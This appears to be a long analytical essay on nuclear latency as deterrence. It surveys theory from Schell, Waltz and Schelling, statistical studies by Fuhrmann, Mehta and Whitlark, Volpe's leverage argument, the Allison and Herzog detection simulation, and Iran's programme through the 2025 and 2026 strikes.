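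Schell later emphasised a less comfortable side of his argument, that the more widely the bomb became available, the stronger the political barriers against building one would have to be. In *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation, he wrote that the bomb was available to some fifty countries by the State Department's count. That figure must include countries with no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

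After the Cold War the political scientist Michael Mazarr developed a version for countries that already had arsenals, in the journal article *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995) and a book he edited two years later. Under the book's definition, which Ford quotes, nuclear powers would partly dismantle their weapons, for instance by taking the warheads off the missiles. They would keep the components so that they could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

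A virtual arsenal of this kind is much closer to a real one than Japan's plutonium is. On Levite and Dalton's scale, it would be close to India and Pakistan in the 1990s. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said in 1993 that there was very little difference between being in their position and having assembled weapons. It would be hard to say the same of a state that needed a year to build a weapon. The argument that virtual arsenals would deter therefore only weakly supports the claim that Japan's capacity does.

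Governments with nuclear weapons have accepted part of Mazarr's reasoning. Since the 1990s, American administrations have treated stored warheads, and later the ability to manufacture new ones, as a hedge that lets them deploy fewer weapons. None has relied on that ability alone. It is also unclear whether a world of virtual arsenals would stay disarmed in a crisis. Acton (2016) examines the conditions under which states would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary was about to do so.

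### Three ways to threaten with an unbuilt bomb

Schell was writing about a world without assembled weapons, so nobody could test his claims. Fuhrmann asks whether latency protects a state in today's world, where other countries have the bomb. He starts from the premise that a threat deters only if the defender can hurt the adversary, there is some chance that it will, and the adversary believes it can avoid punishment by holding back. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the last requirement with an armed guard, whose warning "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't."

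Fuhrmann describes three mechanisms by which a state without a bomb might meet these requirements. The last column shows what happens to each when the state makes clear that it is not racing to build one.

| Mechanism | Threatened punishment | Delay | Effect of visible restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | The state builds a bomb and keeps it | Certain | Essential |
| Delayed attack | The state builds a bomb and uses it | Certain | Helpful, because it lowers the risk of provoking a strike |
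| Doubt | The state uses a bomb it may already have | Uncertain | Harmful, because it removes the doubt |

In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens only to acquire nuclear weapons. Doing so would still punish an adversary, because a nuclear-armed country is harder to attack, may take more risks and could set off a weapon by accident. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that Egypt would "secure atomic weapons at any costs" if Israel built them, implying that Egypt would go without them if Israel did. Israel probably had its first bomb by 1967, so the threat failed, and Egypt never followed through by building its own.

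Deterrence by delayed attack adds the threat of using the bomb once it is built. Fuhrmann argues that this threat can work despite the delay, because governments seldom consider nuclear weapons at the start of a war. President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 came about four years after the first American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, and a capable latent state could build a bomb in that time. In his example, China and North Korea know that Japan has no nuclear weapons but might finish one during a long confrontation, so it may be prudent for them to treat Japan as already armed.

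That argument describes how Japan's rivals ought to reason, but it is not evidence that they do. Japan's alliance with the United States gives them reason to be cautious in any case. Ford, who accepts that latency has some deterrent effect, said in 2024 that one could "only hope" it worked on Xi Jinping.

Deterrence by doubt depends on outsiders not knowing whether a state close to a bomb already has one. They may then fear immediate nuclear retaliation. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device to use against his troops. Iraq had none, though Saddam Hussein had begun a crash programme that August and hoped for a weapon by April 1991. Despite Schwarzkopf's worry, the coalition launched its ground war on 24 February 1991 and liberated Kuwait in four days.

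### Why an adversary may ignore the threat

Delay is the most obvious weakness of these threats, because an adversary may not think far enough ahead. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, wrote that weaponless deterrence required a "world-wide and long-sighted wisdom" that it would be imprudent to count on.

An adversary that thinks ahead may expect to win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. In a 2024 talk, Fuhrmann said that against an invasion like the American one of Iraq in 2003, latency would help only a state that was probably within days of a bomb. He thinks no country without nuclear weapons is likely to be that close today. This is a serious limit on the protection latency offers, because he also thinks nuclear weapons are most useful as insurance against invasion.

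People also give less weight to later costs. Criminologists have found that punishment is less likely to deter crime when it comes after a long delay, and a political leader who provokes another country into building a bomb may have left office by the time the bomb is built. This discounting matters less when the threat is to use the bomb, because a nuclear attack would be terrible even eighteen months later.

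Carrying out the threat would also harm the defender, so an adversary may not believe it. A weapons programme takes money from other purposes, can bring sanctions or drive away allies, and is hard to reverse. Only South Africa has given up weapons it built itself, so a state can normally use the threat to arm only once.

Relying on latency to deter an attack may also provoke one. A rival may destroy the plants before they produce a bomb, or build its own bomb for fear of coming second. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, rejected weaponless deterrence largely because he expected latent states to race each other to build bombs.

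### When latency could work

Fuhrmann thinks that latency can still deter if the state has a known source of fissile material, faces a serious threat and shows restraint.

An enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the time a state needs to build a bomb, which gives an attacker less time to win or to intervene. It also makes rivals consider that the state might build one. Seeking a plant is risky enough to show that a government is serious. When South Korea sought a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to make clear to Seoul that the whole range of its political and security ties with the United States was at risk. Few governments would take such a risk unless they valued the option of building a bomb, so a plant is stronger evidence of a government's seriousness than a speech.

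A state with such a plant usually has a larger programme, which is harder to destroy. Brazil has nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors in four of its states. Engineers can also move centrifuges or hide their parts. Just before the Gulf War, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried some in his garden. Bombing a working plant could also release radioactive material. Fuhrmann argues that these difficulties make a preventive strike less attractive, a claim that the 2025 attacks on Iran severely tested.

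A threat to build a bomb also has to fit the provocation to be credible. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, hardly anyone would have believed that Japan would build a bomb in response. The threat is more believable when a country's survival is at stake. Mao Zedong pushed hard for nuclear weapons after the crisis with the United States over the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and 1955, and South Korea's weapons programme followed several North Korean provocations, including an attempt to assassinate its president.

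Officials sometimes anticipate this reaction. During the Falklands War of 1982, staff of the American National Security Council wrote that a humiliating British defeat of Argentina would make an Argentine nuclear weapons capability "virtually guaranteed". Their prediction was wrong. Britain retook the islands, and Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium, but it never built a bomb.

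Restraint makes the threat conditional. A state can show restraint by keeping to the NPT, doing no work on explosives for a bomb and leaving test sites unprepared. This gives rivals less reason to strike or to arm themselves. Deterrence by proliferation requires restraint, because an adversary that expects the state to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. But a state that proves it has no bomb can no longer use deterrence by doubt.

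Rivals have some reason to distrust a show of restraint. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 21 of the 31 countries that had built enrichment or reprocessing plants by 2012 had built at least one in secret. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that once a state can make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others tend to see its armament as inevitable. Fuhrmann is more optimistic about reassurance but concedes it cannot help when a rival is arming against someone else. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 mainly because it feared the United States, so promises from South Korea would have made little difference.

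### Evidence from military disputes

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their dataset to examine whether latent states face fewer military challenges. Each observation was an ordered pair of countries in one year between 1945 and 2000, so Egypt as a possible challenger of Israel was a separate observation from Israel as a possible challenger of Egypt. They looked at whether the first country started a militarised dispute with the second, which could be anything from a threat or show of force to war. They counted the second country as latent if it had any working enrichment or reprocessing plant, however small, and no bomb.

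With the other variables held at their averages, latency reduced a country's estimated probability of being the target of a dispute by nearly 40 per cent. The association remained when Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active weapons programmes. They did not test whether latency worked differently for states racing to build a bomb, a question that later became central to Fuhrmann's theory.

The 40 per cent is a relative figure, and the absolute change is small because most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. Latent states also differ from other states in wealth, technology and alliances, and a regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. The choice of variables can change the results considerably. In the same study, latent states at first seemed 77 per cent more likely to start disputes themselves, but that association was no longer statistically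 significant once the researchers accounted for weapons programmes.

Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings far from definitive. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark later concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits".

### Evidence from rivals' votes at the United Nations

In his book, Fuhrmann used a design better suited to finding a causal effect. He used votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the foreign policies of pairs of rival countries were between 1946 and 2010. He then looked at how that similarity changed after one rival gained the ability to enrich or reprocess.

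He used matching and weighting to make the comparison pairs resemble the pairs in which one state became latent as closely as possible. He combined these with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similarity among the comparison pairs from the change in the first group. For example, if similarity rose by 6 points in the first group and by 2 among the comparison pairs, the estimated effect would be 4 points. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups and worldwide trends that affect both equally.

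| Programme of the newly latent state | Estimated change in alignment with its rival |
|---|---|
| Restrained | Improved by 8 to 12 per cent, for at least six years |
| Racing for a bomb | Worsened by 10 to 32 per cent |

These results fit Fuhrmann's theory, but they assume that both groups would have changed in the same way if no state had become latent. That assumption is doubtful where restraint is concerned, because a government whose relations with a rival are already improving has less reason to race for a bomb. The improvement could therefore explain both its restraint and the more similar votes.

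Restraint is also hard to measure. Fuhrmann recorded what the latent state did, but his theory depends on what its rivals believed, and even officials of the same government can disagree about another country's intentions. This is partly why he regards the statistics as secondary to the book's case studies.

United Nations votes are a consistent record of many countries' positions over several decades. They can show whether two rivals' public positions moved closer together, as one might expect if latency brought the general bargaining power that Brazil's National Security Council hoped for. They are much weaker evidence of deterrence. A vote usually has few consequences for the government casting it, and most votes have nothing to do with whether it is considering an attack, since two countries can agree about decolonisation or economic development and still prepare for war with each other.

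A similarity score also doesn't show which of the two countries changed its positions. The score rises whether the rival adopts the latent state's positions or the latent state adopts the rival's. For instance, a latent state that wanted to reassure its rival might support the same resolutions against nuclear proliferation, which would raise the score without giving the latent state any influence over the rival.

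Fuhrmann's other tests bear more directly on protection. He finds that restrained states with enrichment or reprocessing plants experienced fewer international crises and could deter their rivals from building nuclear weapons. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict far less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. Crises measure danger better than votes do, but an improving relationship could distort this comparison too.

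Latency may also help a state win protection from its allies. Fuhrmann finds that American allies with restrained programmes eventually received more American troops, which he attributes to a fear in Washington that they would otherwise build a bomb. Ford gives the example of October 2006, when the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo after North Korea's first nuclear test to reassure Japan about the alliance. Japan's foreign minister then said the country was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons. An alliance guarantee can work at once, so it avoids the delay that weakens a threat against an enemy.

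Fuhrmann also thinks that latency helps explain why so few of the capable countries have built nuclear weapons. He argues that more governments would have built a bomb if the capacity to do so had no political value. He also attributes much of the restraint to American alliances. The two explanations are hard to separate in countries such as Japan and Germany, which have both had an American guarantee and a large nuclear industry for decades.

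## The case that latency endangers a state

A latent state has no bomb to punish an attacker with, but its rivals may fear that it could have one within a year and act before then. Even Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, calls latency a path to security "rife with obstacles". Sceptics go further and regard latency as a liability. Kenneth Waltz, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn developed much of the argument by considering a world in which every country had given up its nuclear weapons. Political scientists have since looked for evidence of the danger in the record of sanctions, military disputes and air strikes.

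### The race to rebuild

Waltz thought nuclear weapons prevented major wars by making the consequences of aggression too severe, and he objected to virtual arsenals because they would lose that benefit. Schell had written that factory would deter factory. Waltz, who thought only finished weapons could deter, replied in a 1997 essay that Ford quotes that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods".

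He argues that if two enemies both have missiles that would survive an attack, neither gains much by striking first, because the other would retaliate. But if both have dismantled their weapons, the one that rebuilds sooner has a nuclear monopoly for a time and can use it to destroy the other's factories. Each government would therefore worry constantly that its rival could rebuild faster, and both would continue the arms race by investing in faster production.

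Waltz also revived a Cold War scenario known as the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes territory before its opponents can mobilise. Once the opponents had rebuilt their bombs, they would have to threaten nuclear war to recover a single city, and the aggressor might not believe them and keep it. Waltz expected virtual arsenals to protect allies even less. Many people had doubted America's promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons when it had thousands of warheads, and they would hardly trust the same promise from a country with none.

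Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, doubted that a world without nuclear weapons could exist in any sense that mattered. Switzerland does not really have an army, he wrote, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Likewise, the useful question about a disarmed country is how many weapons it could produce and how quickly. He also thought governments would hide some fissile material from inspectors, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer.

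Schelling worried most about a major war. He expected governments to keep plans for rebuilding nuclear weapons ready for immediate use, and concluded, "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war." Once fighting looked likely, every government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding, so it would start too. The first to finish might bomb its enemy's laboratories and stocks while continuing to arm. It might instead demand, under nuclear threat, that the enemy let in teams to find and destroy its programme, or it might try to kill the enemy's leaders and then demand surrender. Each of these would count as self-defence. Schelling also imagined a better outcome, a crash agreement under which all sides built small deterrent forces under the existing inspections, but he did not rely on it.

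Kahn had made a similar argument in 1960. A country with a lead in rearmament, he wrote, might think it was doing the world "a great public service" by attacking its opponent before a balance of terror returned. He also thought larger arsenals made cheating less dangerous. Ten hidden bombs could decide a war if no other country had any, but they would hardly matter between two countries that each had a thousand.

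Supporters of virtual arsenals have answered these objections. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would adopt a doctrine of firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, expected countries to bring their forces back gradually, so that the first weapons to return would stabilize the crisis. Neither reply convinced Ford. A government about to lose a war might ignore its peacetime doctrine. And if ready weapons stabilize a crisis, as Blair's reply implies, that is a reason not to dismantle them.

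The danger depends largely on whether the slower side's capacity to rebuild could survive an attack. If that side had dispersed and buried it well enough, the winner of the race would gain little by striking. No such race has taken place, so there is little evidence either way. The closest example Schelling gave is the Second World War, which began before nuclear weapons existed and ended after the United States had invented, built and used them.

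Schelling's race is between countries that have all disarmed. Today's latent states often face a rival that already has the bomb, as Japan faces China. Such a rival doesn't need to race, but it may have to decide whether to attack before the latent state finishes a weapon.

### The window of vulnerability

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, uses the phrase "window of vulnerability" for the period when a state is close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but does not yet have one. Its enemies have little to fear while it has only a small research reactor, and attacking it becomes very dangerous once it has deliverable weapons. Between those stages, each technical advance alarms them more, but the state still cannot retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

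Suppose a rival rates the harm from a nuclear-armed enemy at 100 and the harm it would suffer from launching a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop an enemy from acquiring a capability it does not yet have, at 30. If the strike would certainly work, it is worthwhile once the rival thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the enemy will build a bomb. Progress towards a bomb tends to raise that estimate, but it does little to increase the harm from striking until the first weapon exists, when that harm jumps. A strike that would only delay the programme by a few years is worth less, so before attacking, the rival would need to be more certain that the enemy would build a bomb.

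The latent state can try to lower the estimate by promising not to build a weapon. But it keeps the plants, and a later government could break the promise.

Before 2025, the clearest examples of such attacks were Israel's bombings of a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the al-Kibar reactor in Syria in 2007. In both cases Israel wanted to destroy a reactor that could have helped an enemy build a bomb, and neither enemy had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The 1981 strike did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had built an extensive secret programme, including electromagnetic enrichment, which international safeguards had largely missed.

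The targets were reactors, but the usual datasets count a country as latent only if it has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The danger can therefore begin before a state counts as latent. A study that compares latent states with all others may miss this, because it would record an attack on a country with only a reactor as an attack on a non-latent state.

These two cases are also weak evidence about latent states in general. Israel carried out both attacks, against countries that had fought wars with it. Nobody has bombed the enrichment plants of Brazil or the Netherlands. The window seems dangerous mainly for a state with a hostile neighbour that is able and willing to strike.

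Besides military action, Whitlark and Mehta write, the United States has used economic sanctions, diplomatic pressure, cyberattacks and sabotage against countries it caught secretly pursuing a bomb. In 2019 they thought that a state could avoid the worst of these measures by developing latency within the rules of the NPT. They suggested that others might copy Iran, whose path had so far brought it less harm than Iraq's or Syria's. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

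### Sanctions, disputes and offers of cooperation

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark tested whether latency brings security or trouble. They combined data on enrichment and reprocessing plants with several measures of how countries fared in military disputes and bargaining. They found no significant relationship between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes.

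Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The 2015 nuclear agreement had left Iran able to enrich uranium, and some critics feared that this would make Iran more powerful. Mehta and Whitlark argued from their evidence that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and military position than to increase its influence.

Mehta and Whitlark's later study with Mattiacci, *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022), complicates the idea that latency mainly invites coercion. It used event data (records of individual interactions between governments) to examine when the United States offered other countries cooperation. The United States made more cooperative overtures to countries that openly operated laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants. It made fewer to countries that made a concerted effort to hide their plants, whether these were laboratories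 or larger pilot plants.

Mattiacci and colleagues explain this by arguing that latency leaves a state's intentions uncertain, so Washington may try to draw a state with an open programme into a closer relationship before the programme turns into a weapons programme. Whitlark and Mehta give the example of Japan, which received significant American military and economic assistance after 1972 while running an open civilian programme. But an American ally is more likely both to receive offers of cooperation and to let others see its plants, so the correlation does not establish that openness produced the offers.

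### Why the statistical studies disagree

The main studies differ in whom they count as latent and in what they measure.

| Study | How it treats latency | Outcome | Result for latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Any working plant, in a country without a bomb | Being the target of any militarised dispute | Less likely |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Being the target of a violent dispute | No significant difference |
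| Mehta and Whitlark | Enrichment or reprocessing plants | American sanctions | More likely |
| Mattiacci and colleagues | Plants separated by size and secrecy | American offers of cooperation | More for open laboratories, fewer for secret plants |
| Fuhrmann's book | Restrained programmes separated from races for a bomb | Alignment with rivals at the United Nations | Better if restrained, worse if racing |

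Some of these results are compatible. A latent state could face fewer military threats and more sanctions, particularly if the United States uses sanctions instead of force. The results do conflict on whether latency deters attacks.

The findings could differ partly because Fuhrmann and Tkach included disputes that involved only threats, while Mehta and Whitlark looked at violent disputes. If latency discourages threats and shows of force but does little to stop a government that is ready to fight, both findings could be right. Violent disputes are also rarer, which makes a real effect harder to distinguish from chance. A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that latency has no effect.

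A yes-or-no measure of latency also groups very different countries together. About 40 per cent of the plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach identified were laboratories. Romania, with one small laboratory, counted as latent in the same way as Japan. If only large plants deter, including the laboratories will make the average effect look smaller, and if large plants mainly provoke, it will make latency look safer than it is for an advanced programme.

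How a study treats intent may matter more. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 22 of the 31 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants had built at least some of them for military purposes. An average over all latent states therefore mixes countries that were trying to build a bomb with countries that were not. For example, if latency cut the risk of attack by 30 per cent for restrained states and raised it by 30 per cent for states racing to build a bomb, a sample split equally between them could show no effect.

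This kind of mixing appears to affect the results. Mehta and Whitlark found that latent states started more disputes, but Fuhrmann and Tkach no longer found this association once they accounted for weapons programmes. The same could be true of sanctions, because the United States has more reason to punish a secret weapons programme than a Dutch enrichment plant.

States also do not become latent at random. Whitlark and Mehta found that long-running rivalries, alliances and economic capacity made countries more likely to acquire latency, while energy needs generally did not. Of the 32 countries they count as having been latent, ten have had nuclear weapons and another 17 had a weapons programme at some point. Only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had purely energy-related programmes.

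This selection can bias the results in either direction. Countries with dangerous rivals would have more disputes than others even if latency protected them, so a simple comparison could hide a deterrent effect. The comparison could also show a deterrent effect that does not exist, because countries with powerful allies would have fewer disputes even if latency did nothing.

Differences in intent and openness are the most convincing explanation for the conflicting findings. Fuhrmann found opposite results for restrained and racing states, and Mattiacci and colleagues, who studied a different outcome, found opposite results for open and secret plants. The published averages alone can't settle the matter. A better test would apply both research designs to the same disputes and change one design choice at a time.

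### Why a middle level of latency may work best

States sometimes use latency to demand something new rather than to prevent an attack. Political scientists call this compellence. During the Cold War, Japanese officials threatened to keep an unrestricted civilian nuclear programme while pressing the United States to return Okinawa, and Italian officials did the same to seek more military assistance through NATO. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received help with energy.

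*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a state using its ability to build a bomb as leverage must make a credible threat to build one if it gets nothing and a credible promise not to if it gets what it wants. More nuclear capacity makes the threat more credible but the promise less so. A state with hardly any nuclear industry can be ignored, while one on the verge of a bomb may also get nothing because the other side expects it to take the concession and build the weapon anyway.

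The best position is therefore somewhere in the middle. Volpe compared the histories of South Korea, Japan and North Korea and placed this "sweet spot" at the ability to produce fissile material. At that point a threat to build a bomb is serious, but the state can still reassure others with modest concessions, such as limits on its plants. A state closer to a bomb would have to give up more to be believed.

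The theory explains why the same technology has helped some states and harmed others, but it rests on a small number of cases in which the United States was the target. Even a state in the middle range can fail. In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) found that the strategy did not work for many of the countries that tried it. Libya obtained relief from sanctions in 2003, but this was a way out of a bad position, and it had to surrender its latency by giving up its centrifuge programme.

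If a middle level of latency is best, a yes-or-no measure cannot show this, because it would give the same score to a state at that level and to one well past it.

Volpe wrote mainly about compellence, but he suggested that the same tension might weaken deterrence. Brewer applies the point to threshold states, which can easily persuade an enemy that they could build a bomb but find it harder to persuade it that they will refrain if left alone. An enemy that doubts this assurance has less to lose by attacking. This argument challenges the idea that a shorter breakout time always makes a state safer.

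### If detection falls behind

A rival is more likely to trust a latent state's restraint if it expects to notice when the state breaks its word. Allison and Herzog used a simulation to examine what might happen if AI and other new technologies made secret weapons programmes easier, and inspectors and intelligence agencies did not improve quickly enough at finding them to keep up.

They expect language models to supply some of the practical knowledge that weapons programmes used to get only from experienced specialists. Models might also help engineers arrange centrifuges or design reactors, and 3D printing could let them make parts instead of buying them abroad. Better satellite sensors and automated analysis of images and trade records could also improve detection. But governments have usually upgraded their detection methods in steps, after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

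The model gives each side a score and subtracts one from the other:

Relative advantage = ability to hide a programme − ability to detect it

The hiding score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50. The hiding score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which stands for the physical limits on making fissile material. The detection score rises by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. As the hiding score climbs past the detection score, the chance of detecting a secret programme falls, though never below 10 per cent.

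Allison and Herzog assume that about ten capable states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or 5 per cent in total. In some runs they let this rate rise as high as 20 per cent a year when hiding becomes much easier than detection. They also test a large early investment in detection, which adds 32 points over six years and makes the detectors' methods more precise. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

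| Initial doubling time of the ability to hide | Ordinary detection, fixed rate of attempts | Ordinary detection, more attempts when hiding is easy | Large investment in detection, more attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | Less than 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

In the slowest scenario, hiding would overtake detection after a little over six years without the investment in better detectors. In the fastest, hiding improves so quickly that even the better detectors fall behind. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more from controlling the spread of the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb than from improving detection.

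The highest figures depend heavily on the assumption that more states would try. If detection stayed at its 10 per cent minimum for the whole decade and the rate of attempts stayed at 5 per cent a year, the expected number of undetected attempts would be 0.05 × 10 × 0.9, or 0.45, which gives a 36 per cent chance of at least one. The increase from 33 to 76 per cent therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed rise in attempts.

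The growth rates are also uncertain. Allison and Herzog took them from trends in 3D printing, computer chips and AI models, none of which measures how well a state can conceal an enrichment plant. Doubling an AI model's performance on scientific tasks does not halve the size of the building or the uranium that the programme needs. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They also cite Montgomery, a more sceptical scholar, who argues that states may struggle to integrate new technologies into their nuclear programmes.

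Faster progress in concealment would help a state that wanted to get through the window of vulnerability undetected. But it could also endanger a latent state that had no such plan, because its rivals would have less reason to trust a clean inspection report and might act on suspicion alone.

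## Iran from 2015 to 2026 as a test of latent deterrence

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran was less than two weeks from having enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. Some Iranian officials had warned that an attack might lead Iran to build one. These warnings did not prevent the attack, so Iran has become the main test case for latent deterrence. Scholars disagree about why deterrence failed there and whether it would fail elsewhere.

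### How the 2015 deal bought a year

According to the IAEA and Western governments, Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. It then concentrated on enrichment, which Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, regards as hedging. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful.

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials had put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted to extend it to at least a year so that other governments would have time to notice an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

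Three limits together produced the one-year breakout time. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, could not enrich it above 3.67 per cent U-235, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process), which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium.

A rough calculation shows how much time the limits on enrichment level and stockpile added. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of U-235. By Holdren's figures, making that much at 93 per cent from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. If each old centrifuge did 0.9 units a year, the permitted 5,060 would do about 4,600 a year, so Iran would need about 14 months. Using the permitted stockpile would save only about two months, because it held less than a third of the U-235 needed for a bomb. Without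 those limits, Iran could have stockpiled enough uranium at 5 per cent for a whole bomb, and the same centrifuges could have enriched it to 93 per cent in about four months.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

| Date | Estimated breakout time |
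|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal | About a year |
| October 2023 | Weeks |
| July 2024 | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Early June 2025 | Less than 2 weeks |
| November 2026 | Unknown |

The July 2024 figure came from Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state. All these estimates cover only the time needed to produce the fissile material. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* suggests that Iran would probably have needed months more to build a crude device, and a year or more to build a warhead for a ballistic missile.

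### From asset to liability

Brewer studied how Iran used its nuclear capacity between Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 and January 2025. At the start of this period Iran had three ways to deter an attack: allied armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, its own missiles and drones, and the ability to build a bomb.

In the first few months the programme seems to have made Washington more cautious. Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States retaliated. Washington also persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA board meetings of November 2023 and March 2024. American and European officials said they worried that Iran would respond to pressure by expanding its nuclear work. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence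 without a bomb.

However, the Biden administration had other reasons for restraint. It wanted to stop the war in Gaza from spreading, and Brewer says this made the United States an "easy target" for Iran's threats. The United States still struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a militia killed three American soldiers in January 2024. Brewer finds no evidence that the programme ever deterred Israel.

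Iran's threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria on 1 April, and Iran responded with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the general in charge of protecting its nuclear sites warned that threats against them could lead Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine. Fuhrmann calls this kind of threat deterrence by proliferation. Israel replied with a small strike that destroyed air-defence equipment near one nuclear site, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

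Over the next eight months Iran lost much of the rest of its deterrent. Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In October 2024 Israel struck Iran's air defences and the factories that made fuel for its missiles. The Syrian government, Iran's only state ally, fell in December. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats that autumn than in the spring, although an attack had become more likely. Brewer infers that they now thought such threats would invite an attack.

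Iran also moved closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives research that could help them build a bomb. By July the American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, though they still did not think it had decided to build one. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder weapon that it could finish sooner.

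Brewer concludes that Iran's nuclear capability rose over this period while its security fell. This does not show that the programme caused the decline, since Iran turned to nuclear development partly because its other defences were failing. Brewer describes a cycle in which Iran's weakness made the nuclear option more important to it, and its nuclear progress then gave Israel more reason to strike while Iran was weak.

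### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined several days later, striking the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran probably kept much of its enriched uranium. The attacks lasted twelve days and also killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders.

The attacks set the programme back significantly but did not destroy the stockpile, because American bombs could not reach the deepest tunnels. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, a little over ten significant quantities.

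The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Brewer says this larger campaign aimed to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces. He attributes it to Iran's weakness after the first attacks, mass protests in early 2026 and fear that Iran was rebuilding its military. An analysis by the Washington Institute, a Middle East research group, found little significant damage to nuclear sites compared with the previous June. The Stimson Center, another American research group, listed unconfirmed reports of strikes on Iran's atomic energy headquarters and on an explosives testing site at Parchin.

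Iran responded by attacking American bases and Gulf energy facilities and taking control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil leaves. A ceasefire began in early April. In June the two sides signed a preliminary deal to end the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), and left the nuclear programme to further talks.

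The second war does not fit a simple rule that more latency brings more danger. Iran was further from a bomb in February 2026 than in June 2025, yet it suffered a larger attack.

### What Iran still has

Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. According to an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station since June 2025, so it cannot verify what has happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

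Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

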